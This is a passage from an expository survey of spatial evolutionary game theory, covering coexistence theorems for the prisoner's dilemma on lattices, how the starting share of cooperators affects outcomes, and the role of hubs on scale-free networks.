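Both a and m are probabilities about the trails of three players, two rivals for an empty site and a neighbour of the second rival. Here a is the chance that no two trails ever meet, and m is the chance that the second rival's trail meets its neighbour's but neither meets the first rival's. Yuan Zhang estimated from simulations that a is between 0.34 and 0.35 on the cubic lattice, and the identity $2m + a = p_3$ then gives m ≈ 0.21.

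In the one-parameter game this makes θ about 0.62 − 0.30b. Rare cooperators gain if θ is above 0, which means b is below about 2.1. Rare defectors gain if b − θ is above 1, which means b is above about 1.25. Between these two values of b both strategies last forever, with about one-third cooperators at b = 1.5. Cooperators take over below this range, and defectors above it.

The one-parameter game sets S equal to P, but coexistence does not depend on this. In a strict prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.1, θ is about 0.14 and both conditions for coexistence still hold.

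Under birth-death updating, θ is a positive number times R + S − T − P, which is negative in every prisoner's dilemma. This makes the modified game even worse for cooperators than the original, and defectors take over.

| Game on the cubic lattice, small w | Birth-death updating | Death-birth updating |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game | All D | All C if b > 6c, all D if b < 6c |
| One-parameter game, b > 1 | All D | All C up to b ≈ 1.25, then a mixture up to b ≈ 2.1, then all D |

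### Large finite lattices

A finite lattice cannot keep a mixture forever under these rules, but it can behave like an infinite one for a very long time. In *Evolutionary Games on the Torus with Weak Selection*, Cox and Durrett (2018) studied lattices with wrap-around edges, side length L, and d ≥ 3 dimensions, which gives a population of N = L^d.

They compare three periods. Payoffs need about 1/w generations to have an effect. A trail needs about L² generations to spread over the whole lattice, and two trails need about N generations to meet. Which equation applies depends on where 1/w falls in relation to the other two:

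| Strength of selection | What the population follows | For a 100 × 100 × 100 lattice |
|---|---|---|
| w far above N^(−2/d) | The reaction-diffusion equation | w far above 1/10,000 |
| w far below N^(−2/d) but far above 1/N | An ordinary equation for the overall share, with the same φ(u) | w between 1/1,000,000 and 1/10,000 |
| w far below 1/N | The voter model, as if payoffs did not exist | w far below 1/1,000,000 |

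At the intermediate selection strength, trails cross the whole lattice before payoffs have much effect. A cluster's position then no longer matters, but the local arrangement of neighbours still does, because it determines φ(u).

For the strongest of these three ranges, Cox and Durrett also proved how long a mixture lasts. If the modified game favours coexistence and both strategies start with a fixed positive share, the share of cooperators soon comes close to ū. With high probability it stays there for at least

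$$\exp\left(c_0\,N w^{d/2}\right)$$

units of time, where c₀ is a positive constant of unknown size. (Their theorem lets w shrink slowly as the lattice grows.)

We can read $Nw^{d/2}$ as the number of blocks with sides of 1/√w sites that fit into the lattice. As in the contact process, a block that has lost one strategy can regain it from the blocks around it. The theorem applies to games, including the one-parameter game under death-birth updating in three dimensions, where it establishes exponentially long coexistence.

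Weaker selection makes the mixture much less durable. A lattice with 100 players along each edge has 1,000 such blocks at w = 0.01 but only about 32 at w = 0.001. Cox and Durrett doubt that the lifetime grows exponentially with N itself in this setting. For a related infection model with fast random copying, they proved that the lifetime is at most about exp(C·Nw·log L), where C is another constant. The upper and lower limits do not match, and Cox and Durrett suspect that the upper one is closer to the truth.

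This helps explain a contrast in the simulations of Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*. They ran the one-parameter game with b = 1.7 under death-birth updating on a 100 by 100 lattice. The population drifted quickly to a single strategy at a selection strength of 0.01, but kept a fluctuating mixture at 0.1. The quick ending at 0.01 does not show that an infinite lattice would lose its mixture. In three dimensions, b = 1.7 is inside the range where coexistence is proved, and weaker selection just needs a larger lattice to sustain the mixture. However, Cox and Durrett's theorems do not cover two dimensions, so this explanation is only an analogy for the square lattice.

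### Rules under which payoffs have a large effect

If payoffs strongly influence who copies whom, the process no longer resembles the voter model and the method above fails. Nicolas Lanchier and co-authors have studied this case in a series of papers.

Foxall and Lanchier (2016), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, let players update one at a time, at random moments, and copy their highest-scoring neighbour. Players ignore their own scores, unlike in Nowak and May's model. For the prisoner's dilemma, Foxall and Lanchier's theorems apply to an infinite line on which everyone has two neighbours and each site starts as C or D at random:

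| Payoffs in a strict prisoner's dilemma | Outcome on the line |
|---|---|
| 2R > T + P | A frozen mixture |
| 2R < T + P and 2P > R + S | Defectors take over |
| 2R < T + P and 2P < R + S | Not proved |

The same conditions imply that the one-parameter game freezes with both strategies present when b is between 1 and 2. For example, suppose b = 1.5 and two adjacent defectors have at least three cooperators on each side. Using average payoffs, each defector earns 0.75, the cooperators next to them earn 0.5, and the cooperators one site further out earn 1. No player switches, because each defector's highest-scoring neighbour is the other defector, and the highest-scoring neighbour of each cooperator next to the pair is the cooperator further out.

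A random starting arrangement on an infinite line contains infinitely many finite patterns that cannot change, so cooperators and defectors coexist permanently throughout it when players update at random times. The patterns would no longer be fixed if players had a small chance of copying anyone but their best neighbour.

The proof of takeover by defectors uses a similar idea. Under the conditions in the second row of the table, three adjacent defectors have at least a 14.6% chance of never switching, whatever surrounds them. (The exact bound is (1 − 1/φ)², where φ is the golden ratio.) A random start has infinitely many such groups, so at least one survives and expands without limit. For the remaining payoffs, Foxall and Lanchier's conjecture implies that defectors also win. The researchers could not prove it because a block of the losing strategy can suddenly become much longer when it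 merges with others.

Foxall and Lanchier also proved coexistence without assuming freezing, but not for the prisoner's dilemma. They showed that both strategies persist on a line with long-range interactions if the payoffs are symmetric and each strategy earns more against the other than against itself. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet the second condition, because cooperators earn less against defectors than against each other.

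An earlier paper in the series, *Evolutionary games on the lattice* (Evilsizor and Lanchier, 2015), covers death-birth updating without the constant baseline that makes selection weak. Players copy a neighbour with a probability directly proportional to its payoff. The paper proves that cooperators can win some prisoner's dilemmas on an infinite line, such as the one with T = 3.1, R = 3, P = 1.1 and S = 1. The update rule can therefore reverse the winner on the same kind of network, since defectors almost certainly win any such game on a large ring under Cooper and colleagues' rule.

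Evilsizor and Lanchier's coexistence theorem again requires both strategies to do badly against themselves, and it needs a long interaction range. In two dimensions, the proof works only if the payoffs from meeting one's own kind are less than 10⁻³³ times those from meeting the other kind. In their simulations, the strategies coexist under much less extreme payoffs, so this threshold comes from the method of proof rather than the behaviour of the model.

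The first paper in the series, *Evolutionary games on the lattice* (2013), treats payoffs as birth and death rates. It proves that coexistence is impossible on a line with nearest neighbours, except for a negligible set of payoffs, but possible with longer ranges or in more dimensions. Köppl, Lanchier and Mercer (2024), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, allow empty sites and give conditions for one strategy to win. They describe the field's theory of weak selection as precise and its results for strong selection as more qualitative.

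### Does any theorem cover the Fermi rule?

At high noise, the Fermi rule is also a small change to the voter model. The chance of copying neighbour Y is approximately

$$W \approx \frac12+\frac{E_Y-E_X}{4K}.$$

Durrett mentions the Fermi rule but does not analyse it, though the same calculation is straightforward to do for that rule. The player and the neighbour it may copy are one step apart, as under birth-death updating, and the reaction term has the same sign. Defectors should therefore take over in every prisoner's dilemma on an infinite cubic lattice when noise is high.

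Simulations on the square lattice agree with this, since the highest temptation at which Szabó and colleagues found surviving cooperators falls towards 1 as the noise grows. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* reaches a similar conclusion for group games on random networks, though by approximation and not by proof. At very high noise its equations have no mixed phase, and the outcome changes directly from all D to all C when the multiplication factor exceeds the size of the group.

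Szabó and Tőke found mixtures at much lower noise, where players rarely copy a poorer neighbour. These dynamics are far from the voter model, so the same game could end in all D at high noise and sustain a mixture at low noise.

The square lattice creates a second difficulty, because the voter model itself has no lasting mixture in two dimensions. *A complete convergence theorem for voter model perturbations* (2012) nevertheless cites proofs of coexistence in two dimensions for a model of two competing species that is close to the voter model. *A complete convergence theorem for the q-voter model and other voter model* (2023) proves coexistence at equal shares for a class of small changes to the voter model, also in two dimensions. But that class requires the two types to be interchangeable, which cooperators and defectors are not.

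A proof for low noise would need other methods. Many methods for infinite lattices rely on monotonicity, meaning adding players of one type can only help that type later. Evilsizor and Lanchier say the main difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma is that it lacks this property, since extra cooperators also help defectors. Wang, Li and Szolnoki report that theorists are still trying to extend exact solutions to strong selection. Permanent coexistence on an infinite square lattice under the Fermi rule at low noise therefore remains a conjecture, supported by simulations and by proofs for related models.

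## On a lattice, how does the starting share of cooperators change the outcome?

The starting share mainly affects whether cooperators survive the first few generations. If some clusters survive and can keep spreading, the final mixture is usually similar whatever the starting share. The starting share has a lasting effect when patterns freeze, when all-cooperator and all-defector populations are both stable, or when the lattice is too small to contain a cluster that can grow. Size isn't a problem on an infinite lattice because a random start contains every finite arrangement of cooperators infinitely often.

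### Losses first, then growth

In a random mixture, most cooperators have several defecting neighbours, and most defectors have cooperators to exploit. The share of cooperators therefore tends to fall steeply at first. As cooperators become scarce, defectors earn less, while the remaining cooperators are clustered together and earn mostly from one another. These clusters then either grow or disappear.

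In *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior*, Shigaki, Wang and colleagues (2013) call these two stages the enduring and expanding periods. They describe both periods for a typical run that starts with 50% cooperators. When the dilemma is weak and cooperators are rare at the start, a run may skip the enduring period.

Fu and colleagues studied the second stage on its own by placing a square block of cooperators in a lattice full of defectors. Players had eight neighbours, played the donation game, updated one at a time and copied in proportion to the payoff difference. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times on a 125 by 125 lattice and counted an invasion as successful if cooperators reached the boundary.

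When the cost of cooperating was above about 15% of the benefit, every invasion by a block of cooperators failed. Blocks of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 15 by 15 all succeeded when the cost was low enough, but the larger blocks did better as the cost approached that threshold. A large enough block was practically certain to succeed at any cost below the threshold.

Near the threshold, cooperators survived only in clusters of about 60 or more players. A 3 by 3 block has nine, so it needs luck to reach that size before defectors break it up. A 15 by 15 block has 225, so it can lose some and stay above that size.

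Block size made no difference in the snowdrift game. A lone cooperator there can hold out against eight defectors if it earns at least as much as they do. In Fu and colleagues' scaling, the lone cooperator earns 8(1 − v) and each neighbour earns 1 + v, where v = c/(2b − c). The cooperator therefore survives if

$$8(1-v) \ge 1+v, \quad \text{so} \quad v \le \tfrac{7}{9} \approx 0.78.$$

The simulations had almost exactly this threshold for every block size. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator always earns less than its neighbours, so cooperators need a cluster to start from.

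### Does the lattice contain a seed?

Suppose each of N players starts as a cooperator with probability p, independently of the others. A particular block of k players contains only cooperators with probability p^k. On a lattice with wrap-around edges, a square block can start at any of N sites, so the expected number of all-cooperator blocks is

$$Np^k.$$

If each site on a 100 by 100 lattice independently starts as a cooperator with probability p, the expected number of 3 by 3 blocks made up entirely of cooperators is 10,000 × p^9. This is about 20 when p = 0.5 and 0.00001 when p = 0.1.

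| Starting share | 2 by 2 blocks, 100 × 100 lattice | 3 by 3 blocks, 100 × 100 lattice | 3 by 3 blocks, 1,000 × 1,000 lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 625 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 30% | 81 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 20% | 16 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

Halving the starting share of cooperators divides the expected number of 3 by 3 blocks of cooperators by 512, while halving the number of players only divides it by two. At a starting share of 10%, a lattice needs a billion players for the expected number of blocks to reach one. If cooperators can grow only from a 3 by 3 block, a smaller lattice will usually end up with all defectors because it starts without one, even at a temptation where a larger lattice would keep both strategies.

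A block may also fail. If each one survives with probability q, and the blocks are far enough apart to be treated as independent, the chance that at least one survives is roughly

$$1-\exp(-qNp^k).$$

With 20 blocks and a 10% chance each, this is about 86%. The estimate is rough because blocks can overlap and because other cooperators nearby raise the earnings of the defectors around a block. Looser groups of cooperators can also develop into a seed later.

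The smallest cluster of cooperators that can grow depends on the temptation to defect and the update rule. In Nowak and May's model with self-play, a 2 by 2 block can grow when b is below 2. *2×2 games* (Hauert, 2003) gives a rough limit for a fixed update rule in a strict prisoner's dilemma with R = 1 and P = 0, where clusters of cooperators can survive if T < S + 5/3. With S = 0, this is the edge condition b < 5/3 from Nowak and May's model without self-play. A negative S lowers the limit on T because a cooperator on a straight edge also plays against three defectors. Hauert adds that noise in the update rule or irregularities in the lattice tend to shrink this range.

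### Patterns that freeze

If clusters stop growing while they are still small, the final share of cooperators depends on how many clusters formed at the start. Duffy and Janssen worked this out for one model in *The Spread of Cooperative Strategies on Grids with Random Asynchronous Updating*. Their players have four neighbours, don't play against themselves and copy their highest-scoring neighbour. In each round, all players who want to switch strategy take turns in a random order. Scores change after every switch, so a player may no longer want to switch when its turn comes.

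The temptation b is between 1 and 4/3. In this range, the player with more cooperating neighbours always earns more, and a defector earns more than a cooperator with the same number of them. The exact value of b has no further effect.

Duffy and Janssen first followed small clusters of cooperators surrounded by defectors:

| Starting cluster | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| One or two cooperators | Disappears within two rounds |
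| Three in a line | Always becomes a frozen cluster of five |
| Three in an L shape | Half the time becomes a frozen cluster of five, otherwise disappears |
| Four in a T shape | Always becomes a frozen cluster of five |
| Four in any other shape | May grow much larger, but stops changing with probability 1 |

For clusters of four, they proved that the average final size is below 8,919 players. They call this bound crude, and the clusters in their simulations were much smaller.

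These results give the final share when cooperators are rare. For each site, the expected number of three-player lines is about 2p³, because a line can be horizontal or vertical. The expected number of L shapes is about 4p³, because an L has four orientations. Each line leaves five cooperators and each L leaves 2.5 on average, so the final share is

$$5 \times 2p^3 + 2.5 \times 4p^3 = 20p^3.$$

Starting with 3% cooperators therefore leaves about 0.05%. The formula holds on very large lattices when the starting share p is well above N^(−1/3) but well below N^(−1/4). With fewer cooperators, the lattice almost certainly contains no group of three, and the run ends with only defectors. With more cooperators, larger clusters begin to affect the outcome.

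At the other extreme, consider a lone defector among cooperators. It earns 4b, more than anybody else, so its neighbours want to defect. As soon as one of them does, each defector has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b, which is less than 4. The other neighbours can now see cooperators earning 4, so they no longer want to switch. The defectors stay put too, because the cooperators next to them earn only 3. Every lone defector thus becomes a frozen pair, and the number of defectors doubles. The final share of cooperators is

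$$1-2(1-p) = 2p-1.$$

A lattice that starts with 99% cooperators ends with 98%. If the expected number of defectors at the start is far below one, the lattice almost certainly ends with 100% cooperators.

Duffy and Janssen checked both formulas on a 1,000 by 1,000 lattice, with ten runs at each starting share. The cubic formula described the results for starting shares up to 7%, with some deviation, and the linear formula described them from 92% upwards.

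For starting shares in between, they proved only a lower bound. After the first round, no defector has four cooperating neighbours. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours then earns 4, more than any defector can, so neither it nor its neighbours will ever switch. A player also never switches if it and the 12 players within two steps of it all start as cooperators. On a large lattice, the final share of cooperators is therefore almost certainly above p^13, where p is the starting share. At p = 0.5 this bound is only about 0.01%, and the simulated shares were far higher. Still, it implies that a sufficiently large lattice will almost certainly keep some cooperators at any fixed starting share above zero.

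### Five regimes

Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied the same kind of lattice with simultaneous updating. They compared the possible scores of cooperators and defectors on a border and derived five regimes. They simulated the first three on a 40 by 40 lattice from random starting arrangements with 50%, 75% and 90% cooperators.

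| Regime | Range in the one-parameter game | Result of a random start | Effect of the starting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | b from 1 to 4/3 | Large, nearly static areas of cooperators, who are the majority | Very small |
| B | b from 4/3 to 3/2 | Constantly changing mixture with a minority of cooperators | Very small on the average share |
| C | b from 3/2 to 2 | Small, stable clusters of cooperators | Changes how many clusters survive |
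| D | Does not occur | All D | None |
| E | Does not occur | All D | None |

Regimes D and E occur only when mutual defection has a positive payoff. If cooperators and defectors start in separate areas with a straight border between them, the border stays still in D, while the defectors advance in E. With the textbook payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the game is exactly on the line between regimes C and D, and random starts end with only defectors.

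Schweitzer and colleagues also started each of the first three regimes with a single 3 by 3 block of cooperators, or 0.56% of the population. In regime A, the block grew until cooperators made up 52%. In regime B, it grew and split into smaller clusters, which split in turn. In regime C, it grew from nine players to 13 and stopped.

The payoffs in regime C explain why the block of nine cooperators grows only once. With T = 4.5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and payoffs averaged over the four neighbours, a defector next to the block earns 1.875. The cooperator in the middle of each side earns 2.25, so the defector next to it switches to cooperating. A cooperator at a corner earns only 1.5, so the defectors next to it keep defecting. The block gains one player on each side and becomes a diamond of 13. The defectors in the diamond's notches now have two cooperating neighbours and earn 2.75, more than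 any cooperator they can copy, so the diamond cannot grow further.

Clusters of cooperators that can't grow can't make up for an unfavorable start. A higher starting share of cooperators can add clusters, but it can also place them so close together that they trap a defector between them. The defector's high score then makes the cooperators around it switch to defection.

How the starting cooperators are arranged can matter more than how many there are. In regime A, nine cooperators in a block eventually spread over half the lattice, but nine scattered cooperators with no cooperating neighbours would all disappear in one generation.

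Regime A differs from Duffy and Janssen's model only in when players update. The range of b is the same, and scores rank players in the same order. When all players update at once, a 2 by 2 block of cooperators grows until it meets something, so the starting share has little effect. When players update one at a time in random order, clusters that begin with four cooperators eventually stop changing on their own, and at low starting shares the final share of cooperators rises with the cube of p.

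### When a higher start leaves fewer cooperators

In a variant of the model by Schweitzer and colleagues, which they call a true five-person game, more cooperators at the start led to fewer at the end. Each player forms a group with its four nearest neighbours, and everyone in the group plays everyone else. A player belongs to its own group and those of its four neighbours, so it plays 20 two-person games: two with each nearest neighbour, two with each of the four players diagonally next to it, and one with each of the four players two steps away in a straight line. It still copies only from its four nearest neighbours.

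With the regime A payoffs and a random starting arrangement of 50% cooperators, cooperators almost died out within three generations. The few small clusters that survived then grew into large areas separated by thin lines of defectors, and the share of cooperators reached 95%. Starting shares of 75% and 90% led to lower final shares. Starting with a single 3 by 3 block of cooperators also led to a 95% share, compared with 52% in the ordinary game.

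The explanation is that defectors survive where growing clusters meet. With more cooperators at the start, more clusters survive the first generations, and they leave more borders between them. Suppose m clusters grow until they divide a lattice of side L equally. Each covers L²/m sites and has a border with a length proportional to L/√m. The total length of all the borders is then proportional to

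$$m \times \frac{L}{\sqrt{m}} = L\sqrt{m},$$

so four times as many clusters leave about twice as many defectors.

In the ordinary four-neighbour game, a diagonal staircase of defectors between two areas of cooperators can last for the same reason that the diagonal borders of Hauert's frozen islands do.

Shigaki and colleagues found the same reversal in an ordinary two-person prisoner's dilemma. They used 10,000 players on a four-neighbour lattice, simultaneous updating, the "copy the best neighbour" rule and a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.2. Over 100 runs at each setting, cooperation was highest when the starting share was about 15%. Most runs that started lower ended with only defectors, though a few kept both strategies. Runs that started higher always kept both, but with fewer cooperators than at 15%.

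With a 15% starting share of cooperators, fewer and larger clusters survived than at any other starting share, and they spread over nearly the whole lattice. At 85%, many clusters survived the first generations and then blocked one another.

The seed calculation fits this result. A 2 by 2 block of cooperators can grow under these payoffs, and a lattice of 10,000 players with 15% cooperators starts with about five such blocks. At 10% it starts with one on average, which may not survive. The best starting share should therefore be lower on a larger lattice, because a smaller share would still provide a few seeds. Shigaki and colleagues used only one population size, so they didn't test this prediction.

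The reversal appeared mainly when the cost-to-benefit ratio was below 0.3, and it was strongest on the square lattice with four neighbours. In all these cases, a higher starting share of cooperators reduced the risk that they would all die out, even though it lowered the share that survived.

### Games with two stable outcomes

The starting share matters most when all C and all D are both stable. This is the case in the stag hunt, a game in which the best reply is to do the same as the other player. With R = 1 and P = 0, its payoffs have T below 1 and S below 0. In a well-mixed population, cooperators take over if their starting share is above

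$$x_e = \frac{S}{S+T-1},$$

and defectors take over if it is below.

On a lattice, the outcome also depends on how cooperators and defectors are arranged locally. Hauert explains that the payoffs determine how long certain small patterns last, while the starting share determines how likely those patterns are to be present initially. He writes that space affects the long-term outcome most strongly in this class of games.

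In *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) tested starting shares of one-third, one-half and two-thirds under a rule called best response. A player chooses the strategy that would have earned the most against its neighbours' previous choices, rather than copying a neighbour. In the prisoner's dilemma this is always defection, so cooperators die out whatever the network or starting share. In the stag hunt, the starting share affected the outcome, but less than in a well-mixed population.

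On lattices with four or six neighbours, starting with one-third cooperators gave the same results as starting with one-half. In a well-mixed population, the lower starting share roughly halved the range of stag hunt payoffs that led to cooperation.

With eight neighbours, some runs that started with one-third cooperators stopped with both strategies present. For example, when S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, a defector on a flat border keeps defecting. It has three cooperating neighbours and five defecting ones, so it earns 0.6 by defecting and would earn 3 − 3 = 0 by cooperating. A defector at a step in the border has four neighbours of each kind. It switches because it would earn 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 by cooperating and only 0.8 by defecting. The step then moves along the border to the next defector, and the whole row can switch one player at a time.

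Flat and diagonal borders without steps don't move. If all the clusters end up with such borders, the mixture freezes. Otherwise cooperators can take over the lattice, as they did in one run with these payoffs on a 100 by 100 lattice, starting from a one-third share. In a well-mixed population, the same share would have led to all defectors because it is below the threshold of x_e = 0.43.

Roca and colleagues repeated these simulations on lattices of many sizes and found that frozen mixtures became very rare as the lattice grew. This makes sense because a larger lattice is more likely to contain a cluster with a moving border, and one such cluster is enough to restart the others when it reaches them. Freezing therefore occurs mainly on small lattices in this model, but in Duffy and Janssen's model it also occurs on large ones, because the number of frozen clusters there grows in proportion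 to lattice size.

### Early generations can shape the network

The starting share of cooperators can also have a lasting effect if early payoffs change who plays with whom. In *Evolution of interactions and cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2011), 10,000 players begin on a four-neighbour lattice, play the one-parameter game and update simultaneously under the Fermi rule with K = 0.1. After every round, the model adds a few links between players anywhere in the population, strongly favouring those with high payoffs, and it never removes a link.

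With three new links per round, cooperators did best when they started at an intermediate share. They took over the whole population across a much wider range of temptations when they started at 60% than at 20%, but part of this advantage disappeared at 80%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that defectors thrive when there are many cooperators to exploit, which could harm cooperation later, but they say this needs more research. A rough calculation gives this some support. With a random start and b = 1.5, a defector earns 7% more than the average player if 20% cooperate, 25% more if 60% do, and 36% more if 80% do. Each defector therefore receives a larger share of the first new links when cooperators are common. But a defector earns 1.5 times as much as a cooperator in all three cases, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

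These results are also temporary, because the model is designed to keep adding links. If it ran long enough, every player would eventually be connected to every other, and cooperators could not survive at any b above 1. Zhang and colleagues stopped each run long before that point, when the shares of the two strategies had settled.

### When the starting share stops mattering

The successful invasions studied by Fu and colleagues show how a population can reach a state that doesn't depend on how it started. At first, the original block of cooperators changes shape quickly, but their total number hardly rises. Once cooperators and defectors have reached a local balance, the mixture spreads outwards. The chance that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates then stays almost constant, even though cooperators are still rare in the whole population.

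The area behind the advancing front already has the long-run mix of strategies, so once the front has crossed the lattice, the whole population has that mix, whether the invasion began with nine cooperators or 225. The same holds for the wandering colonies under the Fermi rule.

The frozen patterns in Duffy and Janssen's model never reach such a balance because their borders stop moving. Players in Fu and colleagues' model also never copy a neighbour with a lower payoff, but they choose whom to copy at random. This randomness was enough to keep the borders moving in their simulations, and they confirmed that their results also hold under the Fermi rule.

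Cooperators that start as a small cluster can still take a long time to reach their long-run share. The cluster's front moves at a roughly constant speed, so the number of cooperators grows with the square of time, and crossing a lattice with sides twice as long takes about twice as long. A 5 by 5 block makes up 0.16% of a 125 by 125 lattice. If a simulation stops before the front has crossed the lattice, the share of cooperators is low because the expansion is unfinished, not because the starting share has a lasting effect.

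## What changes on networks with hubs?

On a lattice, every player has the same number of neighbours, but in many social networks a few people have far more contacts than everyone else. These hubs can help cooperators survive at a higher temptation to defect, because a cooperating hub is hard to convert and its neighbours tend to copy it. Under some update rules, part of the population on these networks settles on one strategy for good while the rest keeps switching, and the two strategies coexist indefinitely. If players sometimes copy a neighbour with a lower payoff, hubs can instead lead to a takeover by one strategy.

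### Degrees and hubs

A player's degree is its number of neighbours. Researchers usually compare two kinds of artificial network. In an Erdős-Rényi network, every pair of players is equally likely to be linked, so most degrees are close to the average. A Barabási-Albert network grows one player at a time. Each newcomer links to a fixed number of existing players and is more likely to choose those who already have many links.

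In a large Barabási-Albert network, the share of players with degree k falls roughly as k^−3. Networks whose degrees follow a power law like this are called scale-free. A Barabási-Albert network with 4,000 players and an average degree of 4 has about 57 players with at least 20 neighbours, while an Erdős-Rényi network of the same size and average degree almost never has any.

### Why a cooperating hub strengthens itself

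Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in 2005 that Barabási-Albert networks favour cooperation over a wide range of temptations. In their model, each player adds up the payoffs from all its games, so a hub can earn far more than an ordinary player.

Take the one-parameter game with b = 1.5 and a hub with 40 neighbours, half of them cooperators. The hub earns 20 if it cooperates and 30 if it defects. An ordinary player with four neighbours earns at most 6, so the hub's neighbours tend to copy it in either case. What happens next depends on the hub's strategy:

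| Neighbours who share the hub's strategy | Cooperating hub earns | Defecting hub earns |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 30 of 40 | 30 | 15 |
| 36 of 40 | 36 | 6 |

A cooperating hub's payoff rises each time a defecting neighbour copies it. When cooperating neighbours copy a defecting hub, it has fewer cooperators left to exploit. Its payoff eventually falls to that of an ordinary player or lower, and it may then copy a cooperator.

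Peña, Volken and colleagues (2009), in *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks*, followed the largest hub in one simulation. The hub started as a defector, while about half the other players cooperated. After the share of cooperators among its neighbours fell to roughly 30%, the hub switched to cooperation, and more and more of its neighbours followed.

A defecting hub that earns little is especially likely to switch to cooperation if it is linked to a cooperating hub, which earns much more. In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) found that cooperators did better on Barabási-Albert networks, whose oldest players are hubs linked to one another, than on random networks with the same degrees. Szabó and Fáth report that cooperation collapses if the links between hubs are removed.

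Hubs also matter for players who are not hubs themselves. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Miękisz, Mohamadichamgavi and Łącki, 2024) considers a lone defector among cooperators in a Barabási-Albert network with 10,000 players and an average degree of 8. At b = 1.5, the defector earns 12 on average. Its neighbours average about 18.4 links, because players with many links are more likely to be somebody's neighbour. One of those links leads to the defector, so a typical neighbour earns about 17.4, more than the defector. In an Erdős-Rényi network, the same calculation gives neighbours with nine links who earn 8, less than the defector.

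This advantage depends on adding up payoffs across links. If every link also subtracts something from both players' payoffs, hubs lose the most. In simulations with b = 1.5, Miękisz and colleagues found that nearly full cooperation on Barabási-Albert networks changed abruptly to a mixture of cooperators and defectors when the amount subtracted reached about 0.46 per link. At that value, the population moved back and forth between the two states. Neither state was final because players occasionally chose the less successful strategy by mistake. Erdős-Rényi networks had no such abrupt change.

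Peña and colleagues also cite work in which scale-free networks lost their advantage when players compared average payoffs instead of totals. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* likewise found that the results depend strongly on how players update their strategies.

### Fixation one player at a time

*Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies* (Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues, 2007) looked at what individual players do once the overall share of cooperators has settled. Its 4,000 players had an average degree of 4, played the one-parameter game and updated simultaneously. They copied each other with a probability proportional to the payoff difference divided by b times the larger of the two players' degrees.

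After an initial period, some players always cooperated, some always defected and the rest kept switching, so neither strategy took over the population. The switching group was the largest over a wide range of b.

A network of five players is enough to show how this works. Player 2 has links to players 1 and 3, and player 3 also has links to players 4 and 5. There are no other links. Player 1 starts as a defector, and players 3, 4 and 5 start as cooperators. With b = 1.5, there are two possible situations:

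| Player 2's strategy | Player 1 (D) earns | Player 2 earns | Player 3 (C) earns | Player 2 can copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | Player 1 |
| D | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | Player 3 |

Player 1 never copies player 2, because whenever player 2 cooperates, it earns less than player 1. Player 3 never copies player 2 either, for the same reason. Players 4 and 5 have only a cooperator to copy. Player 2 always has a richer neighbour with the opposite strategy, so it switches between cooperating and defecting forever.

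In each generation, player 2 changes from C to D with probability 1/12 and from D to C with probability 1/18. It therefore cooperates 40% of the time. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2007), in *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*, give the general formula for the long-run average share of cooperators:

$$\bar c = \mu(C) + \mu(F)\,\bar T_C.$$

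Here μ(C) is the fraction of players who always cooperate, μ(F) is the fraction who keep switching, and T̄_C is the fraction of time the switching players spend cooperating. For the five players, this gives 3/5 + 1/5 × 2/5 = 68%.

The proof that a finite population must end with one strategy doesn't apply here, because players never copy a neighbour with a lower payoff. Under the Fermi rule with K = 0.5, player 1 would copy player 2 on 27% of its turns while player 2 was cooperating, which would eventually leave only cooperators.

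Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2008), in *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation*, proved that such permanent mixtures exist in networks of any size. In their model, a cooperating hub and a defecting hub have no link to each other but share a set of neighbours. The cooperating hub also has a group of supporters, who have links only to it and to one another. In the one-parameter game, the mixture is permanent if the number of supporters is greater than

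$$b(k+1),$$

where k is the largest number of links that any shared neighbour has to other shared neighbours. Both hubs then always earn more than the shared neighbours who might convert them, and the shared neighbours keep switching. The result also holds in a strict prisoner's dilemma, but the cooperating hub needs more supporters.

Floría and colleagues show, however, that one strategy always takes over on a star network, where a single hub is every other player's only neighbour. At b = 1.5, cooperators win if the hub and at least two other players start as cooperators. Otherwise, defectors win.

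In larger networks, a permanent cooperator can't be next to a permanent defector unless they earn exactly the same, because otherwise the poorer one would eventually copy the richer one. Players who keep switching strategies therefore separate the permanent cooperators from the permanent defectors.

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues call a connected group of permanent cooperators a core. A member with $k_c$ cooperating neighbours is safe as long as none of its defecting neighbours has more than $k_c/b$ cooperating neighbours. At b = 1.5, a member with six cooperating neighbours is safe as long as none of its defecting neighbours has more than four.

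On Barabási-Albert networks, the permanent cooperators always formed a single core that included the hubs, and cores still existed when the temptation to defect, b, was above 2. Erdős-Rényi networks often had several cores, and all of them disappeared abruptly at b = 2. This is probably because the last cores were simple loops, which Poncela and colleagues observed at high temptations. A cooperator in a loop earns 2 from its two cooperating neighbours. A defector who exploits only that cooperator earns b, so defectors can invade the loop once b exceeds 2.

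### How the starting share affects each group

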